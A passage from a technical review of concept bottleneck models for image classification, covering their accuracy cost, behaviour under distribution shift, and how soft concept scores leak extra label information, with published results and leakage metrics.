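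### The cost rises with strictness

A bottleneck can also appear to lose little accuracy because its training lets extra information leak through. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the accuracy of bird models trained with different numbers of concepts. All the models passed probabilities through the bottleneck, but they were trained in different ways. Models that limit leakage, such as independently trained ones, lost more accuracy as the number of concepts fell.

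For a closer look, he kept a random quarter of the 28 attribute groups, which left 22 concepts. The independent model identified 47.61% of the birds correctly, while a hybrid model with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed units identified 73.31%. Both used a ResNet-18 backbone. Their concept predictions were almost equally good, with average scores of 93.90% and 93.65% on a measure of how reliably a model ranks birds that have an attribute above birds that lack it. Concept accuracy therefore does not reflect the 26-point difference in species accuracy.

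Missing concepts explain only part of those 26 points. With 112 attributes, a model that misreads the wing colour can still recognise the species from the many other attributes. With 22, it has fewer others to rely on, so the same rate of misreading lowers accuracy more. A completeness test on the 22 concepts would separate the effect of missing concepts from the effect of misread ones.

Plotting accuracy against the number of concepts is more informative than reporting a single accuracy figure. If a model's accuracy barely falls as concepts are removed, either the remaining concepts are sufficient or the model never depended much on the removed ones. Training a strict model on the same shrinking lists helps distinguish these cases, because its accuracy should hold up only if the remaining concepts are sufficient.

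### Learning from fewer examples

Besides affecting accuracy on a large, familiar test set, a bottleneck might change how many examples a model needs, because concept labels identify relevant features. Koh and colleagues retrained their models on smaller samples. On the knee X-rays, the sequential bottleneck needed about 25% of the data to match the unrestricted model trained on all of it. On the birds, the joint bottleneck had only a slight advantage when data were scarce, and the independent and sequential models were less accurate than the unrestricted one at every sample size.

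In the knee result, the bottleneck model needs fewer X-rays but more labels. The full training set had 21,340 X-rays with one grade each. A quarter of that is 5,335 X-rays, but each has ten concept labels as well as the grade, or about 58,700 labels in total. Koh and colleagues point out that this can still be worthwhile, because a doctor already looking at an X-ray can add labels more cheaply than a hospital can recruit another patient. Koh and colleagues did not retune the models' settings at each sample size, which may have favoured one model or the other.

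Skirzyński and colleagues provide a more extreme case, using 1,000 generated images of completed Sudoku boards, half of them valid. They trained models to tell which boards were valid and allowed them to decline to answer. Each of the 27 concepts is whether a particular row, column or block contains every digit once, and a board is valid exactly when all 27 are true. A standard bottleneck model could classify 79.8% of the boards while staying 99% accurate on those it classified, compared with 2.6% for an unrestricted network held to the same accuracy.

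The researchers suggest that the bottleneck model's task is easier because it learns to check each row, column and block separately, while the unrestricted network must learn the whole rule from one yes-or-no label per board. The bottleneck model also gets 27 extra labels per board, and the comparison doesn't include a multitask network, which would show how much those labels help on their own.

The same rule makes the bottleneck fragile. If it gets each concept wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, it makes at least one mistake on 24% of boards, and at 3% this rises to 56%. When Skirzyński and colleagues lowered the image resolution, each concept detector became only a few points less accurate, but the share of boards the bottleneck could classify fell from 79.8% to 58.8%.

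### What theory predicts

Koh and colleagues also analysed a simple case in which everything is linear. There are d inputs and k concepts, the concepts are noisy linear functions of the inputs, and the answer is a noisy linear function of the concepts. Excess error is the error beyond what the noise makes unavoidable. For an independently trained bottleneck and an unrestricted linear model, they show that with very large samples

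$$\frac{\text{excess error of bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of unrestricted model}} \le 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_Y^2}$$

where σ_C² is the noise in the concepts and σ_Y² the noise in the answer. Take 100 inputs, 10 concepts and an answer noise of 1. If the concept noise is 0.1, the bottleneck has at most 18% of the unrestricted model's excess error. If the concept noise is 10, the bound is 92%, and the advantage may almost disappear. A few cleanly measured concepts therefore help most when the answer itself is noisy. The analysis assumes that the inputs affect the answer only through the concepts, so it leaves out the cost of an incomplete list.

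Hayashi and Sawada (2023), in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They study a linear network with N inputs, one hidden layer and M outputs, trained by Bayesian inference, which averages over all plausible weights instead of choosing one set. Generalization error here is the distance between the true distribution of the data and the distribution the model predicts. With n examples, it is approximately

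$$\mathbb{E}[G_n] \approx \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

so a smaller λ means that the model learns faster. In simple statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters. In an unrestricted network it can be much smaller, because many sets of weights do the same thing. Doubling every weight into the hidden layer and halving every weight out of it, for example, changes nothing. A bottleneck removes this freedom by tying each hidden unit to a named concept. Hayashi and Sawada prove that with K concepts

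$$\lambda_{\text{bottleneck}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(M+N)K$$

With 10 inputs, 5 concepts and 3 outputs, the bottleneck model's λ is 32.5. An unrestricted network of the same size has a λ of 15 if none of its outputs is redundant. But the bottleneck model's error includes its predictions of the concepts as well as the answer, while the unrestricted network predicts only the answer. The higher λ therefore doesn't show that the bottleneck model predicts the answer less well, and doesn't contradict Koh and colleagues.

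A multitask network is a fairer comparison, since it also predicts both the concepts and the label. In this example, its λ is also 32.5 with five hidden units, and 37 with eight. If two of the concepts can be calculated from the other three, a multitask network with three hidden units has a λ of 22.5 and does better than the bottleneck, because the bottleneck still has to learn a separate unit for every named concept, however much the concepts overlap.

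A second paper by Hayashi and Sawada, *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* (2024), shows that leaving some hidden units without a concept label can't raise λ and usually lowers it. If two of the five units are unlabeled and both contribute to the answer, λ is at most 30.5. Part of this improvement comes from having only three concepts to predict instead of five. But whatever the unlabeled units contribute to the answer can't be explained in terms of concepts.

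Both results hold for linear networks with one hidden layer trained on large samples, and Hayashi and Sawada did not test them experimentally. They suggest that the results could apply to a small linear bottleneck on top of a frozen image network, but the results do not cover a deep concept encoder trained from pixels.

### When the background changes

A model can score well on a test set by using cues that fail elsewhere. If most training photographs of ducks show water, the model may learn to recognise water. Koh and colleagues tested whether concepts protect against this. They cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, using one type of background for each species. They then reassigned the backgrounds for the test images, so robins that all appeared against the sky in training might appear on grassy plains in the test.

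The table compares error rates on the original photographs with those of models trained and tested on the altered ones.

| Model | Original photographs | Reassigned backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The bottlenecks are less accurate on ordinary photographs, but their error rate is 13 to 15 percentage points lower when the backgrounds change. Koh and colleagues explain the lower error rate by the fact that species share attributes. Each of the 112 attributes belongs to at least ten species, so "black wings" appears in front of at least ten kinds of background. The wings are therefore a more consistent cue for that attribute than any single background.

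This makes the shortcut harder to learn but does not remove it. In the training images, the place reveals the species, and the species determines all 112 attribute labels. A concept encoder could therefore predict "black wings" by memorising the places where black-winged birds appear. The results suggest that the encoders did some of this. They get about 7% of the attributes wrong here, compared with 3% on the original photographs, and the bottlenecks still misidentify nearly half the birds. The pasted images may also be harder to read in general.

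The joint model's error rate is 4.1 percentage points lower than the independent model's on ordinary photographs, but this advantage also disappears when the backgrounds are reassigned. The joint model may get some of its accuracy from cues tied to the species rather than to the attributes, or it may read useful attributes better in a way that doesn't carry over to the new backgrounds. The published comparison has no multitask network, so we can't tell whether the protection comes from the bottleneck or from training on attribute labels. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

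### When the concept list is too narrow

Concepts can also make a model worse at handling images that differ from its training data. Skirzyński and colleagues built a second benchmark from drawings of fictional robots, which a model has to sort into two types by features such as the shape of the head or feet. The feet come in ten varieties, five pointed and five flat. The training images contained only six of these varieties and the test images contained all ten, so 40% of the test robots had a variety of feet that was absent from training.

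An unrestricted network classified 88% of the test robots correctly. A standard bottleneck that used the general concept of pointed or flat feet reached 84.5%. A second bottleneck, which used the concepts annotators would have listed from the training images, with a separate concept for each of the six foot varieties, reached 77.6%. When a robot has a new kind of pointed foot, all six concepts are false, so the model can't represent that the foot is pointed. Even when the researchers gave this bottleneck the true value of every concept, it classified only 77% of the robots with unfamiliar feet correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

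Two designs that pass more information from the image did better with the narrow list. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept as a vector, reached 85.8%, and probabilistic bottlenecks, which represent it as a distribution over vectors, reached 86.1%. A third design, which uses one shared encoding of the image for both the concepts and the answer, reached 74.0%. When Skirzyński and colleagues retrained it without the concept part of its loss, its accuracy rose 8 points. So learning the narrow concepts made the shared encoding worse for the task, in addition to leaving out useful information.

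In the bird experiment, concepts such as wing colour exclude the background, which was misleading in the test. The robot experiment's six varieties of foot exclude the foot's general shape, which was still informative. A bottleneck helps under a shift if its concepts keep their relation to the answer and the encoder can still recognise them in the new images. It hurts if the list of concepts omits a cue that remains valid, or if the concepts are so specific that new cases fit none of them. Excluding the background can also hurt, because water is a real clue that a bird may be a duck, and ignoring it lowers accuracy wherever ducks still live on water.

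An ordinary test set can't show which of these situations a model will face. A claim of parity therefore needs at least one test in which a suspected shortcut stops working and another with concept variants that were absent from training.

### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes the idea that interpretable models generally have to be less accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argues that many models often fit a dataset almost equally well. If that set of models is large, it is likely to include one that people can understand. In one of Rudin's examples, a few short rules about age, sex and previous offences predict whether a defendant will be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts. Rudin also argues that an interpretable model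 can end up more accurate, because people can see what is wrong with it and improve the data or the features.

The knee and Sudoku results fit this view, because in both tasks the concepts are close to the definition of the answer. Radiologists grade knees by looking for bone spurs and narrowed joints, and a Sudoku board is valid if its rows, columns and blocks are valid. The robot results support the argument about improvement. Someone who noticed that unfamiliar feet made every foot concept false could replace the six varieties with "pointed" and "flat", which adds about seven points in that benchmark.

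On the scene photographs in Places365, the distilled bottleneck is nearly 12 points less accurate than a linear classifier on the same features. This result is harder to reconcile with Rudin's claim that a good interpretable model often exists, but it doesn't refute the claim, because GPT-3's list of concepts may be a poor one and another list might produce a good model. Rudin's argument is also strongest for tables of meaningful quantities, such as age and number of offences, where the concepts are already in the data. With photographs, a model first has to extract the concepts from pixels, and it may make mistakes or lack a concept for what matters.

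Given such gaps, Espinosa Zarlenga would accept some leakage, citing studies in which people value interpretability but put accuracy first. A leaky model may well be the better tool, but its accuracy doesn't support Rudin's claim, which is about models whose reasoning people can follow. Likewise, the bottleneck that reached 96.14% with Perception Encoder supports that claim only if its 4,751 scores convey the concepts they are named after and little else.

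## What soft concept scores carry besides the concept

Havasi and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has to tell cats from dogs using only two concepts, "fur" and "tail". Both animals have fur and a tail, so a model that uses only the true concepts can do no better than guess. Soft scores can get around this limit. The encoder could give cats 0.95 for fur and 0.80 for tail, and dogs 0.80 for fur and 0.95 for tail. All four scores are above 0.5, so each correctly indicates that the concept is present, but the label predictor can identify the animal by which score is higher.

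Joint training rewards the encoder for using concept scores to carry extra information about the label. When a concept is present and its score is p, the concept loss is −ln p, which is 0.051 for a score of 0.95 and 0.223 for 0.80. Giving an image the lower score therefore adds 0.17 to its concept loss. If the difference between the scores tells the label predictor which of two labels is correct, the label loss can fall from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to almost zero. The total loss then falls even when λ, the weight on the concept loss, is 1. When λ is 0.01, as in the joint bird model of Koh and colleagues, the lower score adds less than 0.002 to the total. The encoder can also use a smaller difference, such as 0.95 against 0.94, if the label predictor gives it enough weight.

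A bottleneck has plenty of room for such a code. Identifying one of 200 equally common species takes 7.64 bits. If each score can take two distinguishable levels on the correct side of 0.5, it carries one extra bit, so eight scores are enough to identify any species (2⁸ = 256). The bird models have 112 scores, so all of them could be right about their concepts while a few also encoded the species.

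### The first demonstrations

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* traced the extra information to joint training and suggested training the encoder without the task labels. Soon afterwards, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that soft concept scores can still carry extra information when the encoder is trained this way.

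Researchers took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. The task was to tell odd from even, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every image, so a label predictor given their true values could only guess and would be right 50% of the time. The researchers trained an encoder on the concepts alone and froze it. A label predictor trained on the encoder's probabilities was right 69% of the time.

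Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a concept probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". An image that looks a little like a 4 gets a higher score than one that looks nothing like it, even if both scores are close to zero, so the scores preserve part of the layout of the data. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position alone predicted whether the digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

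In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) reduce the effect to simple geometry. They place four clusters of points on a plane, with the concept true for the upper two and false for the lower two. Each pair contains one cluster with label 0 and one with label 1, so the concept reveals nothing about the label. If the concept's logit is simply a point's height, the centres of the clusters get these scores:

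| Height | Concept | Label | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | 1 | 0.88 |
| 1 | yes | 0 | 0.73 |
| −1 | no | 1 | 0.27 |
| −2 | no | 0 | 0.12 |

Thresholding the soft scores at 0.5 recovers the concept, but their four levels also encode the label. In the experiment, label accuracy averaged 85.6% with soft scores and 49.5% with the same scores rounded to 0 or 1.

Lockhart and colleagues also repeated the digit test, using 3s and 4s as the absent digits. Soft scores reached 67.3% accuracy and hard scores 50.5%. With the absent digits restored, soft scores reached 64.2% and hard scores 59.6%. The hard-score result is almost exactly the 60% that the concepts allow, because about a fifth of the images are a 3 or a 4, for which the concepts determine the answer, and guesses on the rest are right about half the time.

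Mahinpei and colleagues also tested a missing concept. Each example had three independent coordinates, and its label was 1 if at least two were positive. The jointly trained bottleneck had concepts for only the first two. The signs of these two coordinates match half the time, which determines the label. Otherwise the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the true concepts allow at most 75% accuracy, but the bottleneck exceeded 90%. The researchers then tried to predict the sign of the third coordinate from each concept score alone. They measured how often an example with a positive third coordinate scores higher than one with a negative third coordinate, which is 50% for an uninformative score. Both scores reached about 75%, although both concepts are independent of the third coordinate.

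In repeated runs, an unnamed unit added to hold the missing concept did not consistently learn to represent the third coordinate, and the two named scores still carried information about that coordinate.

### Predicting a concept does not exclude other information

Almudévar and colleagues argue that these results follow from the training loss. Let Z be the score for concept C. The concept loss rewards a high I(Z;C), so that the score contains the concept, but nothing in the loss limits I(Z;X|C), the information about the input X that remains in the score once the concept is known.

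The soft score for c1 that also encodes c2, from the OR task, shows the difference. It contains the full bit of information about c1, so it meets the requirement perfectly. But half the time, c1 is 0 and the score also reveals c2, which is another bit, so I(Z;X|C) is 0.5 bits.

Their remedy adds a penalty for this surplus. A second small model predicts the score from the true concept alone, and the encoder pays for every departure from that prediction. Under the paper's assumptions, which include random noise of standard deviation 1 on every score, the penalty becomes a squared distance. In the notation of joint training, the loss for one example is

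$$L_Y + \lambda L_C + \frac{\gamma}{2} \sum_j (z_j - t_j)^2$$

Here z_j is the encoder's score for concept j before the noise is added, and the target t_j is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The weight γ sets how strict the bottleneck is. Every bird with a hooked beak should now get the same score for that concept, whatever its species. If the scores are logits, a probability of 0.95 corresponds to a score of 2.94, and the penalty is almost zero. A probability of 0.80 corresponds to a score of 1.39, and the penalty is 1.3γ, compared with 0.223λ from the ordinary concept loss. The noise also makes small differences between scores hard to detect.

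The researchers tested this on the bird images and on images of objects held by a robot arm, where the task is to name the object's shape. They deliberately left some relevant properties out of the concepts. The table gives task accuracy. The number in brackets is how much of the uncertainty about the left-out properties the model's internal scores remove, beyond what the true concepts remove.

| Model | Robot-arm images | Birds |
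|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 100.0% (35.0%) | 77.4% (3.8%) |
| Standard bottleneck | 99.9% (28.1%) | 77.6% (3.8%) |
| Hard, each concept predicted from earlier ones | 24.2% (28.2%) | 75.5% (3.9%) |
| Penalty, low γ | 92.7% (10.7%) | 78.3% (3.4%) |
| Penalty, medium γ | 46.0% (6.7%) | 77.4% (2.8%) |
| Penalty, high γ | 24.9% (0.0%) | 73.5% (2.4%) |

On the robot-arm images, the standard bottleneck is exactly as accurate as the unrestricted network, but almost none of this parity comes from the concepts. Two very different ways of restricting the scores both lower accuracy to about 25%. Misread concepts cannot explain the drop, because every bottleneck in this test predicted the concepts with 100% accuracy.

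The evidence on the birds is weaker because the strictest penalty lowers the left-out information from 3.8% to 2.4%, and each figure varies by about one percentage point between runs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the extra information is still difficult on more varied images.

The hard model's figure in brackets is high because the researchers measured its scores before rounding. Those scores are as mixed as the standard bottleneck's, but the hard model's label predictor receives only zeros and ones. The mixing is a concern for anyone who reads the internal scores as explanations, but a claim of parity depends on the information that reaches the label predictor.

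### Four causes of leakage

Parisini and colleagues isolate four conditions that increase leakage: weak concept supervision, scores that can carry too much information, missing concepts, and a label predictor that is too simple for the task.

Concept supervision is weak when λ is small. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) varied λ in experiments on handwritten digits described by shape properties such as thickness, width and slant, each rated small, medium or large. The label predictor was a small network designed to produce logical rules.

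| Model | Concept accuracy | Digit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, λ = 0.1 | 83.4% | 98.2% |
| Joint, λ = 1 | 87.9% | 95.0% |
| Joint, λ = 100 | 90.6% | 56.1% |
| Hard | 89.9% | 46.3% |
| Unrestricted | – | 99.99% |

The model closest to parity is the worst at predicting the concepts, so better concept prediction cannot explain its 98.2%.

On the bird photographs, concept accuracy is a less reliable sign that the scores carry extra information. Havasi and colleagues measured how often a model got all 112 attributes right. Joint models with λ at 1 and 0.1 did so in 47.7% and 47.9% of photographs, but identified the species correctly in 75.4% and 82.7%. With λ at 0.01, the model got every attribute right in only 0.1% of photographs and still identified the species correctly in 82.1%.

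In practice, a label predictor can get more from concept scores given as logits than as probabilities. Mahinpei and colleagues tested an example with three mutually exclusive concepts, where the true concepts allow 74.5% accuracy. They got 95.9% with unbounded scores and 89.5% after squashing the scores into the range from 0 to 1. Squashing can be undone, so in principle it removes no information, but it crowds high scores together, and the small differences that remain are harder for a label predictor to learn from. A vector for each concept can carry far more information than a single number.

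Missing concepts raised leakage in 14 of the 15 model classes that Parisini and colleagues compared. Ragkousis and Parbhoo give an example from a bird model that used 45 of the 112 attributes. Its yes-or-no concepts could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers, but the probability of "solid breast pattern" could, because the encoder tended to put it below 70% for the red-bellied species and above 70% for the red-headed one. With the same encoder and a decision tree as the label predictor, accuracy over all species was 46.5% with hard scores and 55.6% with soft ones.

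This extra information is at least partly interpretable. The researchers had adjusted the probabilities to match how often the encoder is right, so it is fair to describe the encoder as "less sure that the breast is solid" for the red-bellied birds. A jointly trained encoder's probabilities can't be read this way, because the loss on the answer can shift them to whatever values help predict the answer.

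A label predictor that was too simple raised leakage in 7 of the 9 model classes that Parisini and colleagues tested for it. In the earlier example of a diagnosis that applies to patients with one or two of three symptoms, the encoder could make a linear rule work by producing these scores:

| True symptoms | Scores | Sum | Diagnosis applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | no |
| One | 1, 0.45, 0.45 | 1.90 | yes |
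| Two | 1, 1, 0 | 2.00 | yes |
| Three | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 1.65 | no |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, and the rule "diagnose if the sum exceeds 1.75" is always right. The concept set is complete and the weights are easy to read, but the rule they describe would fail on the true symptoms. Patients with one symptom would have a sum of 1 and go undiagnosed, while those with all three would have a sum of 3 and be diagnosed.

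### Whether hard concepts stop it

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the difference between 0.80 and 0.95. Combined with independent training, rounding blocks leakage by construction. The encoder trains only on concept labels, so it isn't rewarded for encoding extra information about the answer. The label predictor trains only on true concepts, so it can't learn to use patterns in the encoder's scores.

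Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 gives less protection on its own. Suppose an encoder always misses the hooked beak of one species. A label predictor trained on the encoder's output can learn that this combination of 0s and 1s, with the beak marked as absent, identifies the species. A label predictor trained on the true attributes doesn't learn this rule, so the error only makes it less accurate. If the label loss also trains the encoder, training can produce such errors because they help predict the label, and 112 binary scores can carry far more than the 7.64 bits needed to identify a species.

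In *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) point out that many irrelevant hard concepts together can also convey the answer. They rely on an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues with images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. Each "concept" was which side of a random plane an image's pixel values fell on. In hard form, one such concept predicted whether the digit was odd or even with 55.8% accuracy, and a hundred reached 78.3%. In soft form, a hundred reached 92.4%. A network that used the pixels directly reached 99%.

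Sun and colleagues call the hard-concept result leakage, but it differs from the other cases. The true value of each random concept carries information about where an image lies, so the label predictor uses nothing beyond the concepts' values. The concepts lack meaning, which is the problem that tests with random words address. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a similar theoretical result for continuous scores. If a linear rule on d image features can separate the classes, a number of random concepts proportional to d will preserve this separation with high probability. A long concept list can therefore support high accuracy whatever the words are.

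Sun and colleagues' own design drops the trained label predictor. A fixed table lists each class's concepts, and a class's score is the sum of their probabilities. When the model compares two classes, the concepts they share cancel out, so a slightly different probability for "fur" can no longer separate cats from dogs. But the loss on the predicted class still trains the encoder, and each training image is labelled only with concepts listed for its class. So the encoder could recognise the class first and then raise the scores of the concepts listed for that class.

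### What strictness costs, and what Havasi's model recovers

Independent training with hard concepts lowers accuracy because the encoder and the label predictor cannot exchange information during training (*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, 2025). The two shortfalls described earlier, incomplete concepts and an encoder that predicts each concept separately, lower it further.

Take an unclear photograph of an animal that has either fur or scales, with equal probability. An encoder that treats the concepts separately gives each a probability of 0.5. If the model then draws yes-or-no values at random, it describes a quarter of such animals as having both and another quarter as having neither. The label predictor never saw either description in training. Havasi and colleagues' encoder avoids this because it is autoregressive, meaning that each prediction depends on the earlier ones:

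$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_k p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1})$$

Once the model has drawn "fur", the probability of "scales" falls to zero. The model draws 200 complete descriptions per image, applies the label predictor to each, and averages the results. A concept's probability still affects the answer, but only by changing how often the concept appears in these descriptions. The label predictor has learned from true concepts how to map each description to a label.

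On the hospital records, the autoregressive model predicted the early-warning score correctly in 48.5% of cases, against 46.6% for the plain hard model and 48.0% for the best soft one. On the bird data, its accuracy was 81.7%, one percentage point below that of the best joint model. These results are the best evidence that a bottleneck can come close to a leaky model's accuracy without learning to use leaked information.

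The autoregressive model got all 112 attributes right in 81.4% of bird photographs, and it got the species right in almost the same share. Because the majority vote gives each species one fixed list of attributes, the first few predictions largely determine the rest. The encoder may therefore be choosing a species' list more than detecting each attribute, and rounding the scores can't prevent that.

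The method is also slower than the plain hard model. On the bird data, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 83 seconds instead of 51, and training took 200 epochs instead of 150. On the hospital records, each epoch took more than six times as long. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* describes a later design, the stochastic bottleneck, which avoids step-by-step prediction by learning one joint distribution over all the concepts.

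Rounding also discards the encoder's uncertainty, which can help predict the label. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which the concept can't be determined for any point with label 0, so uncertainty about the concept is evidence for that label. Accuracy was 51.9% with hard scores and 99.7% with soft scores. To keep the uncertainty but remove the other information in soft scores, the researchers ran the encoder repeatedly with random units switched off, rounded each result, and averaged the rounded results. This gave 95.2% accuracy on this dataset, while accuracy on the four clusters and on the digits without 3s and 4s stayed at chance.

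Those votes still leak by the definition used here, since the true concept does not predict the label in this dataset. But unlike most leaked information, they have a meaning that a person can understand, which is that the model can't tell whether the concept is present.

### Gender bias that passes through the bottleneck

*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a bottleneck that describes a scene by its objects hides the gender of the people in it. The test used 20,792 photographs of people doing 200 activities. GPT-3 supplied the concepts, mostly objects and places, and the image-text model CLIP rated how well each concept matched each photograph.

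Their measure, bias amplification, is how much better one can guess a person's gender from the activity the model predicts than from the true activity, after adding random mistakes to the true labels to match the model's performance. The bottleneck reduced bias amplification only slightly, from 8.68% for an unrestricted classifier on CLIP's features to 8.19%, while accuracy fell from 44.1% to 41.5%.

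Tong and colleagues then asked a language model which concepts were most associated with gender, removed the top 46 and retrained the bottleneck, but the bias did not fall. They suspect that the retrained model used the same information in the remaining scores. When they instead set those 46 scores to zero in the original model at test time, so that it could not adapt, bias amplification fell by 0.3 points. A bottleneck trained to predict gender also gave high weights to concepts with no obvious connection to gender, such as "clay", "a mat" and "a goal".

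Some of this may be ordinary correlation, because certain objects appear more often with men or with women in the photographs. Without true labels for the concepts, the study cannot separate this correlation from leakage. Still, one photograph of someone frying food suggests that the small scores matter. The 25 largest contributions to the prediction, which included stove, kitchen and oven, gave "cooking" on their own. The model predicted the correct answer, "frying", only with the other 307 contributions, most of which were small and hard to interpret.

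Setting all but the highest concept scores for each image to zero lowered bias amplification to 7.84% and raised accuracy to 43.4%. Tong and colleagues then trained a second network to predict gender from the model's output, and trained the model to make that prediction fail. This lowered bias amplification to 6.29%, with an accuracy of 42.7%. The same training gave the unrestricted classifier 7.21% bias amplification and 42.8% accuracy. The bottleneck helped only after the researchers had restricted its scores and trained it explicitly against the bias.

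## Measuring how much leaks

A concept score without leakage tells the label predictor exactly as much about the answer as the concept's true value does. In the OR task, the true value of c1 carries 0.311 of the answer's 0.811 bits, or 38.4%. If the model's score for c1 carries more, the surplus has leaked. Parisini and colleagues turn this comparison into the concepts-task leakage score, or CTL:

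$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\{\,r(\hat c_i) - r(c_i),\ 0\,\}, \qquad r(a) = \frac{I(a;y)}{H(y)}$$

Here ĉ_i is the model's score for concept i, c_i is the concept's true value, and r is the share of the uncertainty about the answer y that each one removes. If the score for c1 determines y completely, the first term is 1 and the CTL is 1 − 0.384 = 0.616. The difference is negative when the score carries less information about the answer than the true value does. The formula sets negative differences to zero because they reflect poor concept prediction, not leakage.

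The interconcept leakage score, or ICL, makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts:

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\{\,s(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - s(c_i, c_j),\ 0\,\}, \qquad s(a,b) = \frac{I(a;b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}$$

Here s is the information that two variables share, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, the soft score for c1 might be 0.9 when c1 is 1, 0.3 when only c2 is 1, and 0.1 when both are 0, while the score for c2 is exact. The true concepts are independent, so the second term is zero. The score for c1 has an entropy of 1.5 bits and the score for c2 has 1 bit. They share half a bit, because c2 can be determined from the score for c1 in the half of cases where c1 is 0. The ICL is therefore 0.5/√1.5, or 0.41.

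A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, which can make a serious leak look small. Suppose eight of the 112 bird scores each carry one extra bit and together encode the species. Each of the eight has a CTL of 1/7.64 = 0.13, but the average over all 112 is only 0.009. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage is often uneven across concepts, so each concept's CTL is worth reading. Multiplying the average by the number of concepts gives a rough total, here about 1, though it ignores overlap between scores.

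No threshold separates acceptable scores from unacceptable ones. Parisini and colleagues use the two scores to compare models. They conclude that one model leaks more than another only if both its scores are clearly higher, or if one score is clearly higher and the other is about equal. If one score is higher and the other is lower, they draw no conclusion.

### Testing the scores on models that look alike

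To show that ordinary metrics miss leakage, Parisini and colleagues picked pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy on three generated datasets. TabularToy consists of rows of numbers, dSprites of simple flat shapes, and 3dshapes of coloured solid objects. The table's last column gives the intervention loss, which is the accuracy of a label predictor trained on the true concepts minus the accuracy of the model's own label predictor when given those concepts.

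| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Intervention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | Logits, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logits, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Logits, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

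Both 3dshapes models predict every concept and label correctly. When their label predictors receive the true concepts instead of the predicted scores, one model still labels every image correctly. The other labels only about a third correctly, because its label predictor relies on details of the scores that the true values lack. CTL and ICL identified the leakier model in all three pairs.

An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, could not reliably separate models that leak from models that don't. It uses small neural networks to predict the true value of one concept from the model's score for another, and compares the result with predictions from the other concept's true value. With 112 bird attributes, this takes 12,432 networks. Training them involves chance, so repeating the measurement on the same model gives different results. It also doesn't measure extra information about the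 answer itself. Parisini and colleagues found that the Oracle Impurity Score was about as high for hard, independently trained bottlenecks, which can't leak, as for some models with substantial leakage. CTL and ICL were close to zero for the hard models.

They then trained at least 60 models on most of the datasets and correlated each measure with intervention loss. The generated datasets came in two versions, one with weak correlations between the concepts and one with strong correlations.

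| Dataset | CTL | ICL | Oracle Impurity Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weak | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy, strong | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, weak | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, strong | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, weak | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, strong | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

The correlation for CTL is statistically significant on all eight datasets, compared with three for the Oracle Impurity Score. ICL has a lower correlation than the Oracle Impurity Score on three datasets. Parisini and colleagues write that both of their scores systematically outperform the older one, but the figures support this only for CTL.

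A correlation of 0.84 means that CTL accounts for about 71% of the variation in intervention loss. The skin-lesion correlation of 0.49 is weak, accounting for about 24%, and skin lesions are one of only two real datasets. The models also differed widely in λ, from 0.001 to 10 on the birds. Weak concept supervision raises leakage and makes interventions less effective, so some of the correlation may only reflect λ. The matched pairs are better evidence, especially the TabularToy pair, whose models have the same λ.

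The scores can also help in choosing λ. In ordinary bottlenecks, leakage falls as λ rises but levels off above zero, at a higher level for logits than for probabilities. Beyond a λ of about 10, training may give the task too little weight. On TabularToy, only three of five runs with λ that high exceeded 90% accuracy.

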